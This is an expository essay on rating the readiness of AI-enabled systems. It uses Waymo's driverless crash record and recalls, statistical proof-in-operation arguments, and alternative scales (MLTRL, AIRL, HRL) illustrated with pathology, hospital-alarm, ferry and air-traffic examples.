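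Comparing driverless and human crash rates takes some work because a driverless car company has to report many minor collisions that most people never report to the police. Waymo takes human crash rates from police records in the same counties and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes, and it counts its own crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so it represents actual traffic rather than careful driving. Neither set of data covers driving in snow because the cities included get hardly any.

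A company's account of its own safety needs an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 reports that driverless car operators had filed with the federal regulator between 2021 and 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those off public roads, those with a human driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a knock from a parking gate. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police.

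Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles of driverless operation, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

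The IIHS study isn't fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage, and it relies on judgement about what a reasonable person would report. But insurance claims support its findings. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the overall driving population. Waymo took part in that research too, but three methods with different weaknesses all indicate that the cars crash much less often on city streets.

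Nobody can make the same case for Waymo's competitors. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and its competitors release few or no mileage figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. A competitor may well have a level 9 system, but the public can't verify it.

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past freeway ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem recurred in the autumn, when Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one of the cases that alarmed officials, a car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic.

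California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because the cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second halt in California that year. Waymo said none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. On 19 November it filed a recall that appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars, but was still working on the remedy.

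The same company's cars therefore deserve different levels in different places.

| Where the cars drive | Evidence by late 2026 | Defensible level |
|---|---|---|
| Surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles | 67 to 92 million driverless miles in each area; lower crash rates in both Waymo's analysis and the IIHS study | 9 |
| Surface streets in Austin and Atlanta | 21 million and 9 million miles; lower crash rates in Waymo's analysis only | 8 to 9 |
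| Surface streets in the other ten areas | Driverless rides, but no crash comparison of their own in Waymo's data | 8 |
| Freeways | Rides with real passengers, now suspended, and a recall without a final remedy | 7 |

The 9 in the first row is open to challenge. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the federal safety regulator is examining many incidents in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. Waymo issued a software update in late 2025 to fix this, but most of the violations came after the company said the fix was in place. Regulators are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which one of the cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

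Level 9 seems a better rating for the whole service than 7 or 8, because the crash figures cover a very large number of miles and already include any harm caused by failures to stop for school buses. A strict rater could still argue for 7 or 8 on the grounds that stopping for a school bus is essential, since a failure can kill a child, and that this function is not yet proven. Anyone who assigns level 9 should therefore also note the open investigation.

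Some cars at SAE level 4 are far from this stage. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. TRL 5 is easier to defend than TRL 6, because the prototype failed most of its demonstration, even though the test setting alone might suggest TRL 6.

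### What overrating has cost weapon programmes

Cummings warns that treating a TRL 6 technology as TRL 7 can be very expensive. Her figures come from US weapon programmes, not from AI. She writes that the GAO examined military technologies that programmes had assumed were at TRL 7 but were really at TRL 6, and found that 60% of the cost growth came after production had begun. The programmes had typically declared themselves ready before they finished testing in realistic settings.

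Cummings then asks whether the driverless car industry, with more than $100 billion invested at the time, could survive "a sixty percent or more cost growth". But the GAO figure, as she reports it, is the share of cost growth that came after production began, so it gives no basis for expecting costs to rise by 60%. If a programme with a budget of $100 million ends up costing $110 million, and 60% of that growth comes after production begins, the late overrun is $6 million, or 6% of the budget.

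She also cites Katz and colleagues (2014), who studied 37 weapon systems of the US Department of Defense. By her account, poor understanding of a technology's maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. The study's title also includes cost changes, but she mentions an effect only on schedule. A planner can't tell from statistical significance how long a delay will be. An unusually ambitious programme may also have both immature technology and late delivery, so the immaturity need not be the whole cause.

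Her other military example is the F-35 fighter, which ran into long and costly delays after officials judged it to be at TRL 9. She partly blames its immature software. This case is closer to AI, although it covers only one aircraft.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI-enabled systems. Changing a weapon in production can mean new tooling and a refit of every unit already built, whereas a software company can often update its whole fleet remotely. Waymo finished one of its November fixes before it had filed the recall. Finding a fault late therefore costs less for an AI-enabled system, but in a safety-critical industry the fault may be discovered when it injures someone.

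### What a certificate shows

Level 8 depends heavily on a regulator's approval, which always covers a particular use on a particular date. California, for example, added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit and left the rest in force, so the cars lost approval for one use even though their software was the same as the day before. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

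A finished system can also lack a certificate because the law doesn't provide for one. In 2017 Audi presented a system that could drive in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without constant supervision. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report that the company had serious trouble selling it because there was no clear legal framework. They put the technology at TRL 9, largely because Japan approved a similar system from Honda in November 2020. But an approval is evidence for level 8, and level 9 would need a record of drivers using the system in real traffic jams. They concede that such use was limited in scale.

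A certificate's value depends on the evidence behind it. Before Waymo releases a new version, it prepares a safety case, a formal argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The crash rates published later serve as a check on that process. A safety case is the natural evidence for level 8, and the crash record for level 9.

In the United States, manufacturers bring many medical devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. If the company behind the slide tool obtained clearance that way, with tests on archived slides, the tool would be a level 8 product whose best evidence was at level 4. Pathologists might never have used it on a current patient's slides. A hospital should therefore ask what studies the regulator saw, which patients they covered, and whether clinicians were using the device at the time.

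In a later set of slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings called for much more effort on testing and certification. She also wanted someone to set a limit on how far simulation can count as validation. That limit matters for level 8, because the rubric accepts tests of every function under simulated operating conditions.

Recalls are harder to interpret than certificates. A recall means a product had a fault, but also that somebody noticed the fault and acted on it, which is part of the continuing support that NASA requires at level 9. A device with no recalls may be excellent, or its maker may not be checking for faults. Judging products by the number of recalls alone would penalise the companies that monitor their products best.

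Raters learn more by asking whether the fix worked. Waymo's recall over hand signals followed a crash in which a car obeyed a police officer and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. No further incidents have come to light since the company updated the software. Problems with construction zones and school buses, however, continued after the first remedy. A recurring fault suggests that the developers had not understood its cause, and a rater should treat it as a reason to lower the level for that use.

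### How much use counts as proof

Level 9 requires proof in operation, but its definition does not specify how much. Statistical methods can provide a figure, at least for a system that has not failed yet.

If a system fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour and its failures are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). Setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after *n* hours without a failure, because a higher rate would make such a record even less likely. That rate is *r* = −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. One can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

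To show that a system fails less than once per million hours, a team needs about 3 million hours of operation without a failure. One machine running day and night would take about 342 years to reach that total, while a thousand machines would take about four months, so wide use can produce far more evidence than a trial.

After one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and after three it rises to about 7.8/*n*. A team that has a single failure near the end of its 3 million hours needs another 1.7 million failure-free hours to reach the bound it would have had with no failures.

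In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) examined how far driverless cars must travel to demonstrate that they are reliable. The distance depends on how rare the harm is. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a fatal crash rate for US human drivers of about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' rate is no higher than 1.1, a company would have to drive them about 273 million miles without a fatal crash.

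Even that would only show that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring their actual fatal crash rate to within 20% would take about 96 crashes, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the lower human rate, that many crashes would take almost 9 billion miles of driving.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the first figure, but the rule of three applies only if there were no fatal crashes, and the company doesn't publish deaths as a separate category. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to detect a difference in deaths. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor comparison for city streets.

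The evidence is much stronger for serious injuries because they are more common. With about 3 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound is roughly 0.03 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. The record can therefore support a claim about serious injuries and deaths combined, but not one about deaths alone.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the system stayed the same throughout, but Waymo's changed. The company pools crashes from many software and hardware releases, and its current fleet uses two generations of its driving system. Waymo argues that safety researchers often pool different versions of a technology and that smaller groups would give less certain results. Both points are fair, but the pooled figures describe an average of past versions rather than the one passengers ride in today.

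If every software release needed its own record, hardly any would stay in use long enough to build one. Waymo's cars covered roughly 90 to 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, one release would have to stay unchanged for about a year and a half to complete 273 million miles. Yet the company must change the software when it finds a fault, as it did with school buses. The evidence is therefore always somewhat out of date, and more frequent safety fixes make it go out of date faster.

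The calculation is also less reliable when conditions change. Miles driven in Phoenix in spring are little evidence of how a car will handle ice in a northern city, and the long record on surface streets did not show how the cars would behave in closed freeway lanes. The slide tool has the same problem if its 20 hospitals all serve similar patients.

The failures are also not independent. Three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but cars running the same software may all make the same mistake in the same situation. A fleet can drive millions of miles in ordinary traffic without encountering that situation, and then it can affect many cars in a day.

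Finally, somebody has to notice each failure. A car crash is hard to miss, and the car's sensors record it, but a tumour that the slide tool overlooks may come to light two years later or never. Meanwhile, the hospital's records will list the case as a success. A count of zero failures for such a tool may therefore only mean that nobody has gone back to check.

### Whether level 9 is enough

Bach and colleagues left open whether level 9 is enough for safety-critical use, and whether it ensures that people will adopt a system.

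TRL 9 can't establish safety by itself, because its definition contains no failure rate. A system that harms one user in a thousand can be proven in operation, in the sense that its behavior is well known. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put SAE level 2 driver assistance at TRL 9 because it is an established commercial product. They also note that some drivers rely on it too much, with fatal consequences. Both statements are reasonable, since TRLs measure maturity, and a mature product can still be dangerous in use.

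Critical industries may also need failure rates too low to prove through use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) notes that the most demanding computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion demands without a failure. Engineers of conventional systems make up for the missing evidence with a nearly complete understanding of how the design works and what could go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and nobody can determine it by inspecting the finished model.

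Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can fully check. For example, a guard might stop a machine whenever it leaves a safe range of speeds or positions. The approach works best when the guard doesn't need AI itself. A guard in a car usually does need it, because preventing a collision requires recognising the other vehicle, and recognition is the part that needs machine learning. They suggest using different kinds of perception side by side, so that one may catch what another misses.

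Regulators can't require TRL 9 before any safety-critical use, because a system reaches TRL 9 by operating in its real setting, so somebody has to use it there while it is still at TRL 7 or 8. Cummings wants clear tests to establish that a system is at TRL 7, together with close human oversight. She accepts that slow shuttles in protected areas can be worthwhile even if they aren't flawless. Waymo enters new cities by running trials on closed courses and then phased tests on public roads.

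Waymo also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that modelled when to release driverless cars. In the model, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a serious argument against excessive caution, but it applies only if a company already knows its cars are slightly safer. By the calculations above, establishing a small difference in deaths takes a very long time. Early use is easier to justify when the area is small, a person can step in, and the company has agreed in advance what would make it stop.

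Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that readiness does not guarantee successful adoption. Audi gave up on its traffic jam system in 2020 because of legal obstacles. Public confidence can matter just as much. Teoh and colleagues recall that two notorious crashes were enough to shut down the driverless programmes of Uber and Cruise. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

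A product can also be ready for general use and still not suit the next customer. Bach and colleagues expect most AI-enabled systems to need significant technical and organisational adjustment wherever they are introduced. A hospital that buys the slide tool may have to connect it to an old records system, change the order in which pathologists work and find someone to maintain it. The hospital has to pay for these changes even if twenty others have used the tool for years, and it may decide the tool is not worth the trouble.

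## Scales that add data, people and governance

The slide tool's TRL doesn't cover whether a hospital that buys it can find someone to maintain it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI in public systems, makes the same distinction between a product's maturity, which a TRL rates, and the institutional conditions needed to use it, such as data-sharing agreements and human oversight. Several groups have proposed scales that include such conditions in the rating.

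Their shared objection to the TRL begins with its origin in hardware. *A holistic framework for assessing the uptake potential of EU-funded security research* (van der Lee, Peters and colleagues, 2025) points out that NASA was much more concerned with hardware than with software when it devised the levels. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) says that mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas an AI system that recognises targets well in clear weather may fail in fog. One successful demonstration is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a trained model than for a mechanical part such as a valve.

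Another part of the objection is that a single number doesn't show problems with a system's data, users or governance. A system can reach TRL 7 even if its training data leave out some of the people it will serve, its users don't know its limits, and nobody is responsible for switching it off.

The full definitions of the levels require some evidence on data and users, so a careful rater will have looked at it, but the rating doesn't show what the rater found.

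### Ten levels for machine learning

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) presents the most detailed alternative, the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), which draws on the team's experience in spacecraft engineering and machine learning. MLTRL is mainly a process for building a system. Each level ends with a review, at which a panel either lets the technology move up or lists what the developers still have to do. The panel changes with the work, from one research supervisor at level 0 to representatives of everyone with a stake in the product at level 8.

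| Level | Main work | Data | What the review checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics and a research plan | None required | Whether the ideas are sound and new or useful |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on properties of the model | A sample, real or synthetic | Scientific rigour |
| 2. Proof of principle | Tests in simulated conditions; formal research requirements | Public benchmarks or simulated data | Whether reproducible results support the earlier claims |
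| 3. System development | Sturdier prototype code | Much as at level 2, plus dedicated test sets | Software practice, interfaces, version control |
| 4. Proof of concept | A demonstration in a real scenario | Real data that represent the intended use | Usefulness, data quality, privacy, security |
| 5. Capability | Handover from researchers to a product team | As at level 4, with rules for wider access | Whether the research tests are complete and everyone agrees on the product's requirements |
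| 6. Application development | Product-quality code | Data from new sources and inputs designed to fool the model | Code quality, legal compliance, ethics |
| 7. Integration | Connection to existing systems | A fixed reference set for comparing versions | Data pipelines, test suites, ethics |
| 8. Mission-ready | Tests of the final form under expected conditions | Automatic logs of incoming data | Every requirement, followed by a decision on whether to deploy |
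| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and maintenance | Continuous logs | Whether any part should return to an earlier level; repeated at regular intervals |

Level 8 tests include shadow mode, in which the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. The slide tool could mark every slide in a hospital for a month while the pathologists worked without seeing the outlines. Engineers would learn how well it performs on the hospital's real images, at no risk to patients.

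MLTRL levels don't correspond to the TRLs with the same numbers, although both scales end at 9. MLTRL 4 requires real data, whereas a laboratory demonstration is enough for TRL 4. TRL 9 is stricter than MLTRL 9, because a product enters MLTRL 9 when its owner deploys it but reaches TRL 9 only after it has worked in operation. A newly deployed tool could therefore be at MLTRL 9 and TRL 8.

The team also keeps a TRL Card for each technology. The card lists the owner, the reviewers and the current versions of the code, model and data, and links to an ethics checklist. It also records what developers tend to know but not write down, such as the model's assumptions, biases in the data and unusual cases that cause trouble. For the slide tool, noting that all the training slides came from one make of scanner could save a hospital with another make from a bad purchase.

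Every requirement on the team's list gets a risk score, which is the probability of failure multiplied by a value from 1 to 10 for the component's importance. This formula is poorly suited to a safety-critical industry because a fatal fault can count at most ten times as much as a trivial one. Suppose the code that matches slides to patients has a value of 10 and a 1% chance of failing, while the code that colours the outlines has a value of 1 and a 20% chance of failing. The matching code scores 0.1 and the colouring code scores 0.2, so the colouring code appears to be the greater risk.

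### Going back a level on purpose

The TRL scale has no procedure for setbacks. MLTRL includes one, called a switchback, which returns a component to an earlier level. The component must then meet the requirements and pass the review at each level again, which involves much more than retraining the model.

Some switchbacks follow a discovery. Lavin and colleagues describe a vision algorithm that needs a type of camera the final product may not have, so the team takes it from level 6 back to level 3 and tests it on cheaper cameras. Review panels order other switchbacks, often because budgets or priorities have changed. The rest are built into the process, including one from level 4 back to level 2 for more research and another for systems already in use.

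The MLTRL paper says in its description of level 9 that any changed component goes back to level 7 "or earlier", but its methods section defines a return from level 9 to level 4. The difference is probably that routine changes go back to level 7 and changes that rely on new research go back to level 4. Either way, MLTRL is clearer than the TRL about how an update affects a rating. The changed component drops at least two levels until the team has tested its integration again.

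A switchback is hard for a team that never did the earlier work. Most projects start at about level 3 or 4 with an existing model, and the team may have nobody who knows how to do the research that level 2 requires. Once a project has entered the process, it cannot skip a level. Lavin and colleagues say companies usually take a ready-made model, fine-tune it on their own data and deploy it, which skips levels 5 to 7.

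### From geometry to a pathologist's assistant

One of the paper's examples closely resembles the slide tool. It began at level 0 as a study of how to represent data in curved mathematical spaces, with no application in mind. At level 1, the researchers found that mapping unlabelled data into hyperbolic space, a kind of curved space, arranged the data by their underlying hierarchy. Reviewers suggested trying this on images. At level 2, tests on synthetic data showed that the method could pick out images that differed from the rest and identify how they differed.

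Between levels 3 and 5, the team chose two uses: finding defects in metal surfaces and helping pathologists examine tissue from brain surgery for cancer. The reviews produced requirements that testing accuracy alone would have missed. The tool had to show how certain its results were, users had to be able to interpret them, and experts had to stay involved in the decisions.

During the data checks, the team also became concerned about a feedback loop. Pathologists might give the tool mainly the slides they found difficult, and if a later version were trained on those slides, its training data would not represent ordinary work. The team brought in domain experts early to help design tests for this.

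At level 6 the medical project split, with product work continuing while researchers went back to data processing and consulted clinicians. A pharmaceutical company then took over the tool for levels 7 to 9 and integrated it into its own software, guided by the MLTRL documents. The original team took the metal inspection product through those levels. Data differed enough between sites to upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects, so the engineers added a check for this to their automatic tests.

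This is a believable account of how reviews can improve a product, but weak evidence that MLTRL caused the improvement. The account comes from MLTRL's developers, who report no results from pathologists using the finished tool. A careful team without numbered levels might have consulted pathologists just as early. Lavin and colleagues fairly describe the framework as "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot", because much still depends on the people who apply it.

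Outsiders can seldom use MLTRL. *RAIL* (2026), which merges three frameworks into one scale, notes that MLTRL relies on internal records that published descriptions rarely include. A hospital could ask the maker of a slide tool for its TRL Cards, but a reviewer who has only a journal article can't tell whether anyone held the level 5 review.

### Five thresholds for military AI

MLTRL concentrates on the developer's work, while the AI Readiness Level (AIRL) gives more weight to the organisation that will use the system. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) introduced AIRL for national security, and Browne and Bailey developed it for combat systems the following year. AIRL keeps the idea of stages from first development to use in the field and adds five criteria.

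Alignment is how well the system's behaviour fits the goals, ethical limits and rules that its commanders have set. For example, an armed drone that circles while it looks for a target must respect no-strike zones. Testers look for violations by running scenarios designed to provoke them.

Justified confidence means that test results give good reason to trust the system, including in unusual conditions and with people operating it. Browne and Bailey set no general pass mark. An error rate of 5% may be tolerable in a system that makes recommendations but not in one that controls a weapon.

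Governance covers how an organization keeps control of a system after deployment. Assessors look for independent audits, a record of versions, a way to shut the system down and a channel for reporting problems. They also check the contract, because a buyer without the right to inspect or update a model may have to keep using it unchanged.

Data readiness depends on whether the training and test data cover the conditions of use, and whether new data will keep arriving. A drone's vision system trained on summer images would have low data readiness for winter. Browne and Bailey would give only a moderate rating to a system trained largely on simulations, and would require tests on real data as soon as possible.

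Human readiness concerns the operators, commanders and support staff. They need training, procedures and a usable interface, and they should trust the system about as much as its performance justifies. Exercises can provide evidence of readiness by testing whether operators respond correctly when the AI is wrong.

A system has to reach a minimum standard on each of the five criteria, so excellent test results can't make up for untrained operators. It is fully ready, in a sense comparable to TRL 9, only when all five are satisfactory. The 2025 paper doesn't number the levels or set the minimum standards, so an assessment under it lists which criteria the system has and hasn't met. Commanders may still deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion if the need is urgent, but they would know about the gap and could plan around it.

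Browne and colleagues applied the 2024 version to several hypothetical AI systems with high TRLs, and the systems often fell short on the added criteria. The exercise illustrates the kind of weakness that a TRL can miss, but it can't show how common such weaknesses are in real systems.

### Readiness for human use

A third approach keeps the TRL unchanged and uses a second scale, the Human Readiness Level (HRL), alongside it. The HRL comes from a US standard, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (ANSI/HFES 400-2021). Despite its name, the scale rates how ready a technology is for its intended users in its intended setting.

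Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022), one of whose engineers helped develop the scale, gives the example of an Army system that was not ready for the soldiers who had to use it. Its developers had not fully analysed the users' tasks, had not required that a person be able to carry it, and had given too little thought to its users' physical and mental abilities. The hardware could still have passed its technical tests despite these problems.

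The HRL has nine levels, each paired with the TRL of the same number.

| Level | Human readiness | Technology readiness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have reported basic principles of how people perform and behave | Basic principles observed |
| 2 | The team has defined human-centred concepts and guidelines | Concept formulated |
| 3 | The team has set requirements that support the users' performance | Concept proved by experiment |
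| 4 | The team has modelled the design, tested parts of the task and compared options | Components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | The team has evaluated prototypes in simulations of part of the task | Components work in a relevant environment |
| 6 | The team has demonstrated the mature design in a realistic simulator or the real setting | Prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Representative users have tested the design in the operational environment | Prototype works in the operational environment |
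| 8 | Representative users have tested the completed system in real operations, and it has approval | Completed system qualified |
| 9 | People use the system successfully in the full range of conditions, and someone monitors how they and it perform together | System proven in operation |

HRL and TRL levels with the same number are not equally demanding. HRL 8 requires tests in real operations, while under the JRC rubric a system can reach TRL 8 before anyone has used it in operation. HRL 9 requires somebody to monitor people and the system together, so a product can be used successfully for years without meeting it.

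*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) repeats the standard's advice to keep the two scales aligned, because a gap between them can put a programme at risk. If the technology is far ahead, engineers may discover that users can't follow a nearly finished product and have to rebuild it. If the technology is behind, the gap usually costs less, though a team can waste months perfecting screens for a model that never works.

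The US Department of Defense has adopted the standard for the scale, as its research and engineering office announced in *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). But Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, points out that the standard doesn't specify how to produce the data behind a rating. It relies on an organisation's existing policies, so companies with little experience of human factors, which have the most to gain from the scale, have the fewest policies to rely on.

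### A ferry and an airport tower

*Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation* (Johnsen and Aminoff, 2024) applied the HRL scale to a project to build an autonomous ferry that people would supervise from a control room on shore. The ferry was at TRL 4 to 5 but only partly met the requirements for HRL 1 and 2.

This gap is less alarming than it looks, because the project had already done a lot of work on human factors. Nobody had documented that work systematically or matched it to the standard. Johnsen and Aminoff took the existing material and added what was missing. For level 1, they described how a person's job changes from steering a ferry to monitoring one. For level 2, they wrote guidelines for alarms and for the information operators need, recorded likely human errors, and chose measures such as workload and situational awareness. The next step, for level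 3, was a systematic search for hazards.

The low rating therefore reflected both missing documentation and work that had not been done, which a single number can't distinguish. The assessment still seems to have been useful, since guidelines for alarms are much easier to write before anyone has built the control room. However, this was a single case, and it was too early in the ferry's development to tell whether the assessment had made it safer.

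Stroeve and Everdij, of the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, and Kirwan use both scales in a framework for aviation. An assessment team first determines the system's TRL and HRL, then uses them to choose suitable methods. For example, experts can inspect an early design at HRL 1, while from HRL 5 upwards they recommend simulations with real operators. The team then constructs scenarios in which something goes wrong and uses them to assess up to ten areas, including safety, security, human factors, liability and efficiency.

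The team rates each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If it can't tell from the evidence which of two ratings is right, it records both. A design with even one unacceptable area stays at its current level. The resulting profile has up to ten entries, so a manager can see, for example, that a system is efficient but has a security problem.

The test case was an assistant, at TRL 5 to 6, for tower controllers at Alicante Airport in Spain. It predicts when approaching aircraft will land and suggests an order for arrivals and departures on the single runway. The developers trained its prediction models on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, and licensed controllers tried the prototype in a realistic simulator. The assistant has not gone into operation there.

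The way controllers accept a suggestion shows why a second scale can help. When the assistant proposes a new order, the affected entries blink on the screen for ten seconds. A controller who disagrees clears the aircraft in a different order. If the controller does nothing, the new order stays on the screen. This saves clicks at busy times, but even with a flawless prediction model, a controller who was looking out of the window may not realise that the order has changed.

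Stroeve and colleagues call the Alicante case a first step towards validating the framework empirically, and say that its lessons are qualitative. The only AI-based systems in operational use in cockpits and air traffic control rooms are tools for tasks that are not critical to safety, so nobody can yet compare the framework's assessments with accidents or near misses.

### When the lowest dimension decides

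Unlike the NLR framework, which leaves its ten results separate, a model that Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues published in 2019 combines its dimensions into one level. As *RAIL* summarises it, the model rates the specification, the algorithm and four aspects of the data: whether they exist, whether their format and quality are good enough, whether their use is legal, and whether the team has the expertise to interpret them. The lowest rating becomes the overall level, as in NASA's rule for a system's weakest part.

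Suppose the slide tool has a mature algorithm and excellent images, but the hospital that supplied the images never had permission to share them. The legal problem then determines the result. This is sensible because the company may have to withdraw the model however well it works.

When the overall rating is the minimum across dimensions, adding a dimension can lower the rating or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A scale with many dimensions therefore tends to rate the same systems lower than a scale with few. Requiring systems to pass every gate has the same effect. If 80% of systems pass each of five gates, and the results are independent, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, pass all five. The true share would probably be higher, because good teams tend to do well on several gates at once. Even so, when systems with high TRLs fall short on a broader scale, some of the shortfall comes from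 the number of dimensions or gates.

The minimum rating also hides how many dimensions are weak. A tool with one weak dimension can receive the same level as a tool with six, although the first may need a month's work and the second may need to be restarted from scratch. Anyone who reports the minimum should publish the separate ratings with it.

### One hospital alarm, four ratings

Suppose four hospitals have used the same version of a deterioration alarm for three years. The software reads the pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results of every adult on a general ward. It sends an alert to a nurse's phone when it predicts a patient will need intensive care within twelve hours. The hospitals record which alerts were right and which patients the alarm missed, and its overall performance has been good and steady.

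The training data include only 40 patients on dialysis, whose blood results can look alarming even when the patients are stable, and nobody has tested the alarm separately on them. The developer tried out the alerts with experienced day nurses in a simulated ward, but at night, agency nurses with no training on the alarm look after twice as many patients. The hospitals don't record how anyone responds to an alert, and no one has clear authority to switch the alarm off.

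| Scale | Rating | Evidence that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | 9 | Three years of routine use with documented performance |
| MLTRL | 7 | No separate tests on dialysis patients |
| AIRL | Not fully ready | Gaps in data, governance and staff training |
| HRL | 6 | A convincing simulation, but no test of the alerts with night nurses at work |

The TRL is highest because it depends on the alarm's record in use, which is good. MLTRL calls for tests on critical scenarios and patient groups before a system leaves level 7, and a sensible risk table would have included people on dialysis. Three years of use alone don't raise the HRL, because HRL 7 calls for a test with representative users and the developer tested only day staff.

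AIRL is the hardest to apply. The gaps in data, governance and training are clear, but alignment is debatable. The hospitals want to know who is becoming dangerously ill, but the model was trained to predict who would be moved to intensive care. Those moves also depend on whether a bed is free and whether doctors think intensive care would help. One assessor could decide the prediction is close enough to the hospitals' goal, while another could fail the alarm because it may overlook very ill patients doctors would have kept on the ward.

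The ratings differ partly because of how strictly a rater reads the evidence. If the alarm's intended use is "all adults on general wards", a strict TRL rater could refuse level 9 until someone has examined its record on dialysis patients. The ratings also overlap. The dialysis problem affects both MLTRL and AIRL, and the night nurses affect both AIRL and HRL, so a hospital that counted three unfavourable ratings against one favourable one would count the same faults twice.

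The hospitals could remove the dialysis problem in a day by excluding dialysis patients from the alarm's intended use. But the nurses would then need another way to monitor those patients, and none of the four ratings would show whether the nurses had one.

### What the extra dimensions cost

Each added dimension requires someone to make a judgement. Browne and Bailey call alignment partly a normative question, admit that assessments of human readiness can be subjective, and warn that governance can turn into box-ticking. They recommend an independent team of assessors because developers tend to be optimistic about their own systems. This would help reduce that bias, but two independent teams could still disagree about the deterioration alarm.

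The extra work also takes time. An AI system may need thousands of simulated missions to produce enough evidence, and operators can't finish their training until the system, or a good simulator, exists. Browne and Bailey think the delay is worth it for weapons. The balance is less clear in a hospital, because patients may die while a useful alarm awaits final review. Browne and Bailey, like Lavin and colleagues, recommend a lighter version for simple or low-risk systems, which is sensible but makes ratings harder to compare.

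The scales are already harder to compare because some share abbreviations. In the US standard, HRL means the readiness of a technology for its users. Browne and Bailey use it for the readiness of the users themselves, so an alarm with excellent screens and untrained nurses could score high on one HRL and low on the other. Van der Lee and colleagues, who propose six scales to accompany the TRL, use HRL for a "Holistic Readiness Level" that combines all seven. They warn that problems may arise when readiness levels multiply without agreed definitions. AIRL also has a second meaning, as the name of the unified scale in *RAIL*.

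Some new scales are also open to the objection that they reduce readiness to a single number. *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (2024) describes how the answers to a standard set of questions lead to one human readiness level (HRL). Readers can't tell from an HRL of 6 whether the problem is the screens, the workload or the choice of people in the tests.

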